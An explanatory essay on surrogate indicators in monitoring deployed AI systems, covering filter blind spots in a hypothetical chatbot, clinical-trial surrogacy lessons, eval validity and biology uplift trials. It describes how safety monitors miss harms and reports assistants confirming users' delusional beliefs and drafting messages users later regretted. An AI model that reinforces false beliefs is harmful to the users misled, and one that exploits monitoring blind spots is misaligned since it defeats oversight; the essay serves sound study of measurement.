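# Surrogate indicators in AI monitoring and the harms they miss

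## Surrogate indicators and how AI systems are monitored

A surrogate indicator is a quantity that people record in place of a harm and treat as a sign of it. Doctors track blood pressure because strokes come late and most patients never have one. Police forces track reported crimes because nobody can observe every crime. Companies that run AI systems also rely on surrogate indicators once a product is released. They would like to know how many people it hurts, but their figures are mostly by-products of running the service, such as how many conversations took place, how many a safety filter flagged, and how many users pressed the thumbs-down button. How well these figures indicate harm depends on how harmful events get recorded and how many never do.

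Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, use "monitoring" to mean any measurement of an AI system after it has gone into at least partial use. They wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories, from whether the system still works as intended to whether it "promotes human flourishing", and they found methods and even vocabulary immature in all of them.

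### Terms, and a chatbot to try them on

The *target harm* is the harm one wants to know about, defined so that someone could in principle count cases of it. "Conversations in which the chatbot confirms a delusional belief" more or less meets this definition, because two people could read the same transcript and see whether they agree. "Damage to users' wellbeing" is still too vague. The *surrogate indicator*, or indicator, is whatever people record instead of the target harm. Machine learning researchers often call it a proxy.

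Most indicators come from logs and feature-based filters. A *log* is a record of events that a system or its operators make while the system runs. A *feature-based filter*, or filter, is a rule or trained classifier that flags cases based on features it can detect, such as words or patterns.

The remaining terms are quantities, which a hypothetical chatbot can illustrate. It has 1,000,000 conversations a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. In 100 of those, the user makes an explicit dangerous request and the chatbot complies (cause A). In the other 900, the chatbot gradually reinforces a user's false or self-destructive beliefs (cause B). The provider's filter catches 90% of the harmful conversations from cause A and 5% of those from cause B.

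| | Harmful conversations | Caught by the filter | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A: explicit dangerous requests | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Cause B: gradual reinforcement of beliefs | 900 | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| Both | 1,000 | 135 | 865 | 13.5% |

The *detection rate* is the share of all harmful cases that the indicator picks up. For the filter as a whole, it is the average of the rates for the two causes, weighted by each cause's share of the harm: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5%. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are harmful, flagged or not, here 0.1%. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, here the million conversations. If the chatbot's traffic doubles and nothing else changes, the raw count of harmful conversations doubles too, even though the product is no more dangerous. A *blind spot* is a cause or kind of harm for which the detection rate is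 near zero, and cause B, at 5%, is close to being one.

The filter flags 2,000 conversations, of which 135 are harmful and 1,865 are harmless. The provider has the flagged conversations but not the counts in the table.

The detection rates in the example are made up, but the 0.09% prevalence of cause B is plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. It found what it calls severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of them, meaning that the assistant confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information.

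### From an event to a count

Suppose a user starts to think his colleagues are spying on him. Over about forty exchanges, a chatbot agrees with him and treats a glitch on his laptop as proof. (Sharma and colleagues describe a cluster of real conversations much like this one.) A week later, he accuses his manager in writing and loses his job. Six things have to go right before this case appears in any statistics.

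1. It happens. The worst of the harm is the lost job, which comes a week after the last message.
2. It leaves a trace. The conversation does. The dismissal leaves none with the provider unless he comes back and mentions it.
3. Someone logs the trace. A provider will often keep the transcript, at least for a while. Had he run an open-weight model on his own computer (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), the developer would have nothing.
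4. The filter flags it. No single message contains a threat or asks for anything forbidden, so it probably doesn't.
5. Somebody reviews the flag. This depends on how many people work through the pile and what they read first.
6. Somebody counts it. The reviewer needs a category to put the case in, and if the form offers only "weapons", "self-harm" and "other", it ends up under "other".

The losses compound, so if each of the five steps after the event itself keeps 80% of what reaches it, the final count contains about a third of the cases, although no single step looks bad. In the chatbot example, most of the loss occurs at step four. Even if all 1,000 harmful conversations leave a transcript and the provider logs every one, the filter passes on only 135. If reviewers have time for 500 of the 2,000 flags and pick them at random, they will come across about 34 of those conversations.

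Some harm never gets past the second step, most obviously when it comes from what a user does after closing the window. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for conversations in which the distortion had demonstrably taken effect. They found that users acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted their actions, typically sending a message the assistant had drafted, in 0.018%. They regard both figures as a likely lower bound, because a person who regrets following the advice has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Many users never feel that regret, and most of those who acted on false beliefs continued to hold them.

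Harm to other people is missing for a similar reason. The former partner who receives the drafted message, for example, is not part of the conversation. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that an employer has no record of the work questions an employee asks from a personal account. Some harms may also be spread so thinly over thousands of people that nobody could observe them in any one person. Rao and colleagues repeat a question from the research on AI incidents about how a reporting system could capture such harms.

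### The four indicators in common use

Usage logs are the most basic of the four. They record users' requests, the system's replies, times, errors, costs and, for systems that act through other software, the steps taken. They are good evidence of exposure, but are evidence of harm only once a person or program has checked them for a particular harm.

A program generates filter flags by reading a model's output. The program may be a list of forbidden patterns or a trained classifier, and increasingly it is a second language model. A flag can trigger an automatic block, in which case nobody learns what would have happened without it. The number of flags also depends on where the operator sets the threshold, so lowering the threshold raises the count even if nothing outside the monitoring system has changed.

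Few users bother to give ratings. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or that only the unhappy ones respond. A user whom a chatbot has harmed may also still be happy with it. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

Public incident counts are the only one of the four that outsiders can check. A harm is counted only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and reports it, and in practice the counts depend heavily on news coverage.

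The man who lost his job would add one to the conversation count. His conversation would probably not be flagged, and he may well have given it a thumbs-up. He would also add one to the incident count if a journalist heard about him.

### Why hardly anyone measures the harm directly

The alternative to surrogate indicators is to find out what happened to people, but delay is one obstacle. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who describe the true outcomes of deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and some effects can be detected only by following the same users for months.

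Following users over time raises privacy problems. Sharma and colleagues had Anthropic's own data but still had to study single transcripts, without linking one person's conversations over time. This is a serious restriction for studying harms that build up gradually, since a belief that grows a little in each of twenty chats may look mild in every one of them. Outside researchers are even more restricted, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without the user's consent.

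The rarer a harm is, the more conversations someone must read to find cases of it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a person who reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations will find one harmful case on average, and more than a third of the time will find none. Collecting 100 cases requires reading about 100,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that takes over 8,000 hours, and the reader needs enough training to recognise cause B.

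Language models have made reading conversations much less work. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard conversations with no bearing on the question and a larger one to grade the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. This is probably as close to direct measurement as anyone has come at this scale, but it is still an indicator. In their test, the screening step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The larger model came within one grade of the human label more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-grade scale, because it accepts a severe case graded as moderate. The screening also deliberately removed users with malicious intent, so the study provides little evidence about harm from cause A. When NIST (2026) announced the report by Rao and colleagues in March, it listed how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the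 open questions.

So operators fall back on the data they already record. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is rather than where the object was lost.

### How much testing the indicators have had

The reliance on surrogate indicators would matter little if people had checked the indicators against the harms and found that they track the harms well. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, give the best available picture of how much checking there has been. They reviewed 94 sources on monitoring machine-learning systems in real use, of which 37 were academic and 57 were "gray" literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 94 sources, 78 present an approach or a tool. They found no formal evaluation for 45 of these, while 24 report tests on fixed datasets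 or in controlled settings and nine report an evaluation in live operation.

Like the previous section, they attribute the widespread use of proxies to true outcomes arriving late or never. In the meantime, operators mostly watch for change, such as whether a model's inputs still resemble its training data or whether its outputs have shifted. Such a shift need not make the model worse, and a model can go wrong while its inputs stay stable. Only two of the 94 sources monitor whether the relation between the inputs and the correct answers has changed, which is what operators most need to know. The scores that one language model gives another have the same weakness, since they stand in for the judgement of a user or an expert and may not agree with it.

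Fifteen sources report the lack of true outcomes as a problem, and eight offer help in the form of proxy metrics and surrogate indicators. Naveed and colleagues, however, list the reliability of those proxies as an open problem.

The review establishes an absence of published evidence for the indicators, but it does not show that they are bad. Vendors may test their products and keep the results to themselves, and the review deliberately left out methods supported only by benchmark results. The lack of evidence is worst for generative AI, where interest is now greatest. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 33 are tool websites. One vendor reports having monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which shows that customers use the tool but not whether it finds anything.

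Naveed and colleagues propose a form of random audit that samples both flagged and unflagged cases and compares them with expert review or later outcomes. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 *Issues in Science and Technology* essay on AI oversight, proposes a similar check at the institutional level, a standing review of whether each metric still correlates with the risk it is meant to track. Neither the audits nor the reviews are currently routine.

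### Three ways to go wrong

When harm continues but the figures look fine, people tend to blame the indicator, and sometimes they are right. In the 855 missed conversations of cause B, the indicator clearly does not register the harm, and a better filter or a different indicator would help.

An indicator that registers a harm does not help if nobody acts on it. A reviewer might open one of the 45 cause B conversations that the filter catches, see that something is wrong, find no procedure for it and close the file. Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyse, respond) and found far more support for detecting problems and sending alerts than for working out causes or responding. Thirty of their sources report unclear responsibilities or missing skills. A workshop participant in the report by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear "what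 the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A more sensitive filter can make this worse by lengthening the review queue.

The remaining possibility is that nobody ever defined the harm. Participants also said that it is often unclear what to monitor, and a standard configuration can pick up technical changes while it overlooks harm to users. Sharma and colleagues had to define user disempowerment before they could measure it. Under their definition, which is open to dispute, a user is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They also had to decide what to exclude, such as the loss of a skill when someone who has GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. Because transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, in most cases they could measure only the potential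 for such harm.

Without one, the error is very hard for insiders to see. Suppose the chatbot provider's policy mentions only dangerous requests. Its staff honestly test the filter against every kind of harm in the policy and find a detection rate of 90%, which is correct by their own definition.

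## When an indicator can stand in for a harm

Death is about as well defined as a harm can be, and in the 1980s cardiologists had an indicator that tracked it. Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these survivors are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed likely that patients who took them would live longer.

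Beta blockers, which also act against irregular rhythms, had already reduced deaths after heart attacks, which gave the idea some support. But according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the sponsor's account of the study that tested the idea, nobody knew whether they did so by calming the rhythm or in some other way. A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, and its results were good enough for a full trial to start enrolling in 1987.

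### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The trial took patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a portable recorder to see whether the extra beats went away. Patients continued only if a drug worked, and the trial then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits reached this stage. This design favored the indicator, since every patient in the comparison had extra beats that a drug could suppress.

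The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part early. After an average of ten months, patients on these two drugs were dying more than twice as often as patients on placebo. Journal Watch's summary of the final analysis reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
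| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the excess came from arrhythmia, the very thing the drugs were supposed to prevent.

The correlation between extra beats and death was real. Patients whose beats were easy to suppress later had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. A cardiologist comparing these two groups without a placebo group would have credited the drugs with the responders' longer survival. The responders probably lived longer partly because their hearts were healthier to begin with, since fewer of them had a history of heart failure or earlier heart attacks.

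Watching for side effects would not have helped much either, because fainting, heart failure, non-fatal heart attacks and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in both groups. The investigators found the problem only by comparing deaths between the groups, and even then they could not say how the drugs were killing people.

The biostatistician Thomas Fleming sums up the lesson as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". In a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), he distinguishes between using an indicator to identify who is at risk and using it to judge a treatment. Correlation is enough for identifying people at risk, and extra heartbeats remained useful for that. Judging a treatment requires knowing how deliberately changing the indicator affects the outcome.

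### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Write Z for the treatment a patient receives, S for the indicator and Y for the outcome, and let f(Y | Z) stand for the distribution of the outcome among patients who receive treatment Z. Prentice's definition of a surrogate is then

f(S | Z) = f(S) ⇔ f(Y | Z) = f(Y).

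The treatment changes the indicator if and only if it changes the outcome, so a test for an effect on the indicator is also a test for an effect on the outcome.

Fleming gives examples of a treatment changing the indicator but not the harm, and of the reverse. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have a high count of helper T-cells, but raising the count with interleukin-2 does not affect transmission. In children with a rare immune disorder, gamma-interferon cut serious infections by 70% without affecting bacterial killing, the laboratory measure that researchers had planned to use as the endpoint. If they had relied on that measure, they would have rejected an effective drug.

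To check the definition directly, one would need a large number of trials. Researchers therefore use four criteria that they can check within a single trial:

1. The treatment affects the indicator: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y).
3. The indicator predicts the outcome: f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y).
4. For patients with the same value of the indicator, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S).

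The last criterion, called "full capture" here, matters most. The arrhythmia drugs meet the other three, since they reduced the extra beats, they changed the death rate (by raising it), and the beats predicted death. They fail on full capture. If the drugs had affected deaths only through extra beats, patients whose beats were reduced by a drug should have died less often than patients on placebo.

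### Why the criteria are hard to use

Prentice called his own criterion "rather restrictive", and other statisticians soon complained that it was also hard to verify. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) describes the difficulties. One is that the criteria require a statistically significant treatment effect on the outcome, and a researcher who has already shown that effect no longer needs a surrogate.

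Full capture has a different problem, which is that researchers must show that the treatment has no remaining effect after they adjust for the indicator. If they find none, the indicator may have captured the whole effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect the rest. Small trials are therefore more likely to pass the test if finding no remaining effect counts as proof of full capture.

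An indicator can fail the criteria even when it is closely correlated with the outcome. In data from two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer, the indicator was the time until the cancer progressed, the outcome was survival, and the treatment added a third drug to two others. After allowing for treatment, the correlation between indicator and outcome was 0.94. The criteria still failed because the effect on survival narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.079). An alternative measure, the proportion of the treatment effect that the indicator explains, came out at 134%, although a proportion should not exceed 100%. In a trial on age-related loss of vision, treatment had no significant effect on either the indicator or the outcome, so the procedure had to stop without a result.

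Passing the criteria does not establish a causal link either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points to common causes that affect both the indicator and the outcome. Among the heart patients, one with few extra beats on placebo probably has a fairly healthy heart, while one with few extra beats on flecainide may have a badly damaged heart whose symptoms the drug is hiding. Comparing the two groups at the same number of extra beats therefore compares people whose underlying heart health may differ. Only an experiment that controlled the indicator itself would avoid this problem.

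*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial planners, describes the criteria as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". That seems about right, though full capture is still the best short description of what an indicator should ideally do.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and colleagues replied to the difficulties by changing the question. Instead of asking whether the indicator captures everything within one trial, they ask whether its response to treatment predicts the outcome's response across many trials. For patient j in trial i, they write

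S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + error

Y_ij = μ_Yi + β_i Z_ij + error.

The μ terms are each trial's baselines, α_i is the effect of treatment on the indicator in trial i, and β_i is the effect of treatment on the outcome. If the pairs (α_i, β_i) lie close to a line across trials, researchers can predict the effect on the outcome in a new trial from the effect on the indicator alone, and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. This is called *trial-level surrogacy*. Statisticians measure it with R²_trial, the share of the variation in β across trials that α accounts for. R²_indiv separately measures how closely the indicator and outcome agree in individual patients.

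The approach benefits from differences between trials in their patients, doses and designs. These differences usually make results harder to combine, but a relationship that holds despite them is more believable. The method needs many trials, and the ovarian cancer researchers had only four. Buyse and colleagues therefore treated the hospitals within the two larger trials as separate units, which brought the total to 50.

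How high R²_trial has to be is a matter of judgement. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, report that Germany's health technology institute uses fixed cut-offs, though they expect the right value to depend on context. They also describe a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the indicator that would justify concluding that the treatment also improves the outcome. If the relationship between indicator and outcome is loose, this threshold can be larger than any real treatment achieves. They quote guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that an association between the two in individual patients is not enough.

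Some indicators can stand in for a harm. A meta-analysis of 18 colon cancer trials found that treatments which delayed or reduced recurrence after surgery lengthened survival in proportion. Fleming cites this as a success but notes that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Death from the disease follows recurrence so soon that waiting for deaths would not have taken much longer.

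An indicator that predicts outcomes for one kind of treatment can also fail to predict them for another. Statins lowered "bad" cholesterol by about 30%, and the size of the reduction predicted the effect on survival. Researchers later combined torcetrapib with a statin to raise "good" cholesterol as well. Both cholesterol figures improved, but the investigators stopped the trial early because more patients were dying. The earlier evidence was sound for statins, but torcetrapib worked by a different mechanism. Doctors may have made a similar mistake with the arrhythmia trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended its conclusion from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. Trial-level surrogacy holds for a particular combination of indicator, outcome and class of treatments, and people tend to forget the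 class of treatments.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call what happened with the arrhythmia drugs the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the indicator, and a better indicator goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as its example.

The natural reply is that the indicator must have been a mere correlate, and that a real cause of the outcome would have been safe. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that this reply fails. Let ACE stand for the average causal effect of one thing on another, and let higher values of S and Y be better. Then it is possible that

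ACE(Z → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(Z → Y) < 0.

A treatment can lower an outcome even when it raises the indicator on average and the indicator raises the outcome on average.

A treatment can improve an indicator while harming people in a way the indicator doesn't reflect. Fleming's example is epogen, a drug for the anaemia of kidney failure. Patients whose hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) was ten points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. A higher dose raised hematocrit by nearly ten points, so doctors could expect at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate rose by 30%, and Fleming suspects blood clots were the cause.

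The paradox can also arise when the indicator and the outcome share a cause. If a damaged heart causes both extra beats and death, a drug that suppresses the beats doesn't repair the heart, so even mild toxicity makes the drug harmful on balance.

The paradox can arise even when the treatment affects the harm only through the indicator and nothing else causes both. This can happen if the treatment improves the indicator in one group but the indicator affects harm only in another. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 900 write alarming things only as a joke. For each of the other 100, every alarming exchange leads to one episode of real harm. An update reduces alarming exchanges by one a week for each user who is joking and adds one a week for each user at risk. The weekly total falls by 800, which looks like an improvement because alarming exchanges do cause harm on average, but the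 update causes 100 more episodes of harm a week.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) summarises several attempts to rule out the paradox in advance. Some statisticians have found conditions that exclude it on average and that researchers can test against data. Others have put bounds on the share of individuals for whom a good reading hides harm, which matters because an average can improve while some people get worse. These results are useful, but they need information about the outcome. If that information comes from earlier studies, researchers have to assume that the new treatment behaves like the old ones. This assumption can fail and lead to harm, as it did with torcetrapib.

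A graph of past trials at least shows when a treatment improved the indicator but worsened the outcome. Data on how the indicator and the outcome correlate across patients can't show this, however much of it is collected.

### Testing changes to a language-model product

Companies that run language-model products face this problem every time they change something. They test the new version on a stored set of tasks, often with a second language model as the judge. These offline tests are called evals. To find out how the change affects users, they have to run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and takes time. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify works out when a company would be justified in releasing a change based only on evals. He borrows the answer from clinical trials, treating each product change as a trial.

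He separates four claims that people make when they call an eval valid.

| Level | What has to be true | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge scores single answers as a person would | Agreement between judge and human labels |
| Cross-system | The eval ranks different models as people would | Benchmark scores against human preferences |
| Unit | For each user, the change affects the outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured on the same users |
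| Trial | Changes that improve the score more also improve the outcome more | A record of past changes with both effects |

Companies mostly collect evidence for the output and cross-system levels, but the decision to release depends on the trial level. The unit level is the same as full capture. Ordinary evals cannot test it, because they score answers to stored tasks while the outcome concerns real users, so the two measurements don't share a unit.

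One might hope that full capture, where it holds, would guarantee trial-level surrogacy. Schultzberg proves that it does not, by constructing an example. In every change to the product, the outcome depends on the change only through the score, so full capture holds perfectly. But the strength and the direction of the link between score and outcome vary from one change to the next. Four kinds of change are equally common:

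| Effect on the score | Effect of one point of score on the outcome | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +½ | +1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

The outcome has a one-half chance of getting worse whether the score rises by one point or two, so a team that sees a two-point rise learns nothing about the outcome.

The reverse is also possible. If each change shifts the score and the outcome by exactly the same amount, and the remaining variation in the two is unrelated noise, then the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly. Full capture still fails, because one user's score is only a noisy reading of what the change did, and knowing which version the user had adds information about the outcome. These examples are artificial, and in practice the two properties may often occur together, but neither implies the other, so a team needs separate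 evidence for each.

### Noise, judges and mixed classes

So a team has to look at its past changes and see whether the two effects moved together. The obvious way is to correlate them, and the obvious way underestimates the relationship. Both effects are estimates from finite samples, and noise in either one blurs the pattern. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 across past changes and measurement adds 1, so the reliability of the eval figures is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and measurement adds another 0.09, a reliability of 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed one comes out at

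0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that sees a correlation of 0.24 might drop a fairly good eval. Schultzberg corrects for the bias by subtracting the known measurement noise before computing the correlation. In simulations with 200 past changes, this removes most of the bias, although some remains when the data are very noisy.

He then tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After exclusions there were 183 comparisons. Both quantities were measured well, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, so noise could not explain the low corrected R² of 0.023. To keep the risk of a harmful release at 10%, the rating would have had to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the rule,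 every headline had to go to an A/B test.

Schultzberg's analysis shows that an indicator can be precise and still provide almost no information about the outcome, but it does not show that evals are useless. He chose an eval that measures clarity and an outcome that measures clicks, and there was little reason to expect clear headlines to get more clicks. He pooled ten classes of headline, none with more than 27 comparisons, and the results for each class are too uncertain to establish or rule out a relationship.

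The judge can distort a comparison if it is less accurate on one version than on the other. Suppose it recognises 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new version writes in an unfamiliar style. In Schultzberg's example, a real improvement of 2 percentage points then appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Running more tasks doesn't correct this error and only makes the team more confident in the wrong answer. A judge that is equally inaccurate on both versions distorts the comparison much less, because it shrinks all the effects by the same factor. For a safety filter, a constant detection rate therefore matters more for comparing versions than a high one.

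Pooling different kinds of change can also create a correlation that is absent within each kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change with an R² of zero in each and gets 0.81 by pooling them, because one class has higher averages on both measures. He regards benchmark comparisons between very different models as the extreme case. Better models tend to do better at everything, so a benchmark can look like an excellent predictor across models and still predict nothing about the next update to a single model.

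The outcomes in Schultzberg's paper are measures such as engagement, revenue and the share of support requests resolved. None of these is a harm, and a product can do well on all of them while hurting people. The mathematics would be the same if Y were a harm, but the data would be much worse. Take the chatbot from earlier, with harm in 0.1% of its conversations, and suppose that updates typically change this rate by about a tenth, or 0.01 percentage points. An experiment with 100,000 conversations on each version measures the change with a standard error of about 0.014 points. The reliability is then only one third, and a true R² of 0.6 would show up as 0.16 even with a good eval. This assumes that somebody correctly classifies 200,000 conversations for every update.

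### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

One indicator of AI risk, a model's score on difficult biology questions, has been tested in a randomized trial. Developers ask these questions because a model that knows a lot of virology might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The harm depends on how much more an ill-intentioned person can do with the model than with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this harmful capability uplift and define it as performance with the model divided by performance without it, so a value of 1 means no uplift. They think benchmarks don't measure uplift, and neither do exercises that stop as soon as a model has produced something dangerous, because those exercises don't test what a person could do with it.

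Models were scoring well on the biology tests by 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether they also helped novices in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either mid-2025 language models or the internet only, on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without (6.6%).

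The trial had too few completions, four against five, to establish that the indicator had raised a false alarm. The high scores suggested that the models would greatly help novices, but the models made no visible difference to the main result. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a standard 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected it less than a third of the time.

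Hong and colleagues also made a secondary estimate that pools the separate tasks and so uses more of the data. In contrast to the primary estimate, it found success on a typical task to be about 1.4 times as likely with a model, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models having reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. Reading the trial as proof of no risk mistakes a failure to find an effect for a finding of no effect, which is the same error that makes full capture hard to verify.

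Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to guard against this error. They argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should decide in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A claim of safety should then require an equivalence test to check whether the whole plausible range lies below that value. They give a fivefold increase as an example. By that standard the laboratory trial is fairly reassuring about the models it tested, since 2.62 is well below 5, but it offers no reassurance to someone who would worry about a doubling. The trial cannot settle the choice between two and five, which is a judgement about how bad the harm is and how many people might attempt it.

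The trial gives good grounds for not reading a high score on the biology tests directly as a large uplift, but it does not establish whether the tests are a valid surrogate. Prentice's criteria can be applied no further than in the eye trial, because nobody has demonstrated an effect on the outcome. A trial-level analysis would have only one pair of effects, which is too few to fit a line. The laboratory tasks are also a stand-in, since researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon.

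Vaccaro and colleagues propose to build up the missing record by fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then forecast uplift for new models and run human trials as spot checks or when a forecast looked alarming. This is trial-level surrogacy with models in place of treatments. It is probably the right direction, but Schultzberg's warning about pooling applies. Successive models improve at nearly everything, so benchmark scores and uplift could rise together over several generations even if the scores didn't predict the difference in uplift between two models of similar strength. The regression would also need many more trials than exist. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

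### Accepting an indicator provisionally

Drug regulators often cannot wait for proof either. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if the company shows an effect on an indicator, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company may then sell the drug. Because the indicator might not be valid, the company must also run a confirmatory trial, and the agency can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

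*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu et al., 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in 20 of the 46 uses (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten were off the market for that use, and seven had no final decision.

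The 43% only approximates how often the indicators were right, because some trials were unfinished and a trial can miss a benefit that exists. Still, for more than half of these uses, patients had been taking a drug for years without evidence that it did what they took it for. The confirmation also had a weakness. At least nine of the 29 conversions came without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Among all the conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, the most common basis was a delay in the growth of the cancer, which is another indicator.

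Weir and Taylor recommend more approvals of this kind, for payment as well as licensing decisions, with a reassessment once trials have measured outcomes that matter to patients. This would be fairly easy to adapt to AI. A developer could release a model based on a benchmark, provided that the study of actual outcomes already had a design, a deadline and an agreed consequence if the result was bad. The harder problem is that models may be replaced before the study is finished. A cancer drug is still the same drug when its confirmatory trial ends five years later, but when the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models came out in February 2026, the leading developers had already released newer ones.

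## Indicators that miss the main cause of harm

Most harms have more than one cause, and an indicator rarely detects all of them equally well. The chatbot filter from the first section detects 90% of the harm from explicit dangerous requests (cause A) but only 5% of the harm from gradually reinforced beliefs (cause B), so its overall detection rate depends on how common each cause is.

Write s_k for the share of all harm that comes from cause k, and d_k for the detection rate for that cause. With n causes, the overall detection rate D is

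D = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + … + s_n d_n.

For the chatbot, this gives 13.5% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05). The d terms depend on the filter, but the s terms depend on what the chatbot and its users do, so D can change from month to month even if nobody changes the filter.

Cause k makes up s_k d_k / D of the cases caught. Cause A accounts for a tenth of the harm but 0.09/0.135, or two thirds, of the harmful conversations that the filter catches. Staff who read all 135 of these conversations would reasonably conclude that dangerous requests are their main problem.

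### A falling count and rising harm

Suppose the provider acts on that conclusion by training the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests more often, which halves cause A. Over the same period, cause B grows by a fifth.

| Conversations per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cause A | 100 | 50 | −50% |
| Harmful, cause B | 900 | 1,080 | +20% |
| **All harmful** | 1,000 | 1,130 | +13% |
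| Caught, cause A | 90 | 45 | −50% |
| Caught, cause B | 45 | 54 | +20% |
| **All caught** | 135 | 99 | −27% |

The filter works as it did before, but its overall detection rate has dropped from 13.5% to 8.8%. A provider that had measured the 13.5% in an earlier audit and divided the new count by it would wrongly estimate 733 harmful conversations and report a fall of more than a quarter.

The example holds for a wide range of increases in cause B. Each harmful conversation from cause A adds 0.9 to the count on average and each one from cause B adds 0.05, so the count gives cause A 18 times the weight. If cause A falls by 50 conversations a week and cause B grows by more than 50 but less than 900, the count falls while total harm rises. An increase of 900 would double cause B and return the count to its old level.

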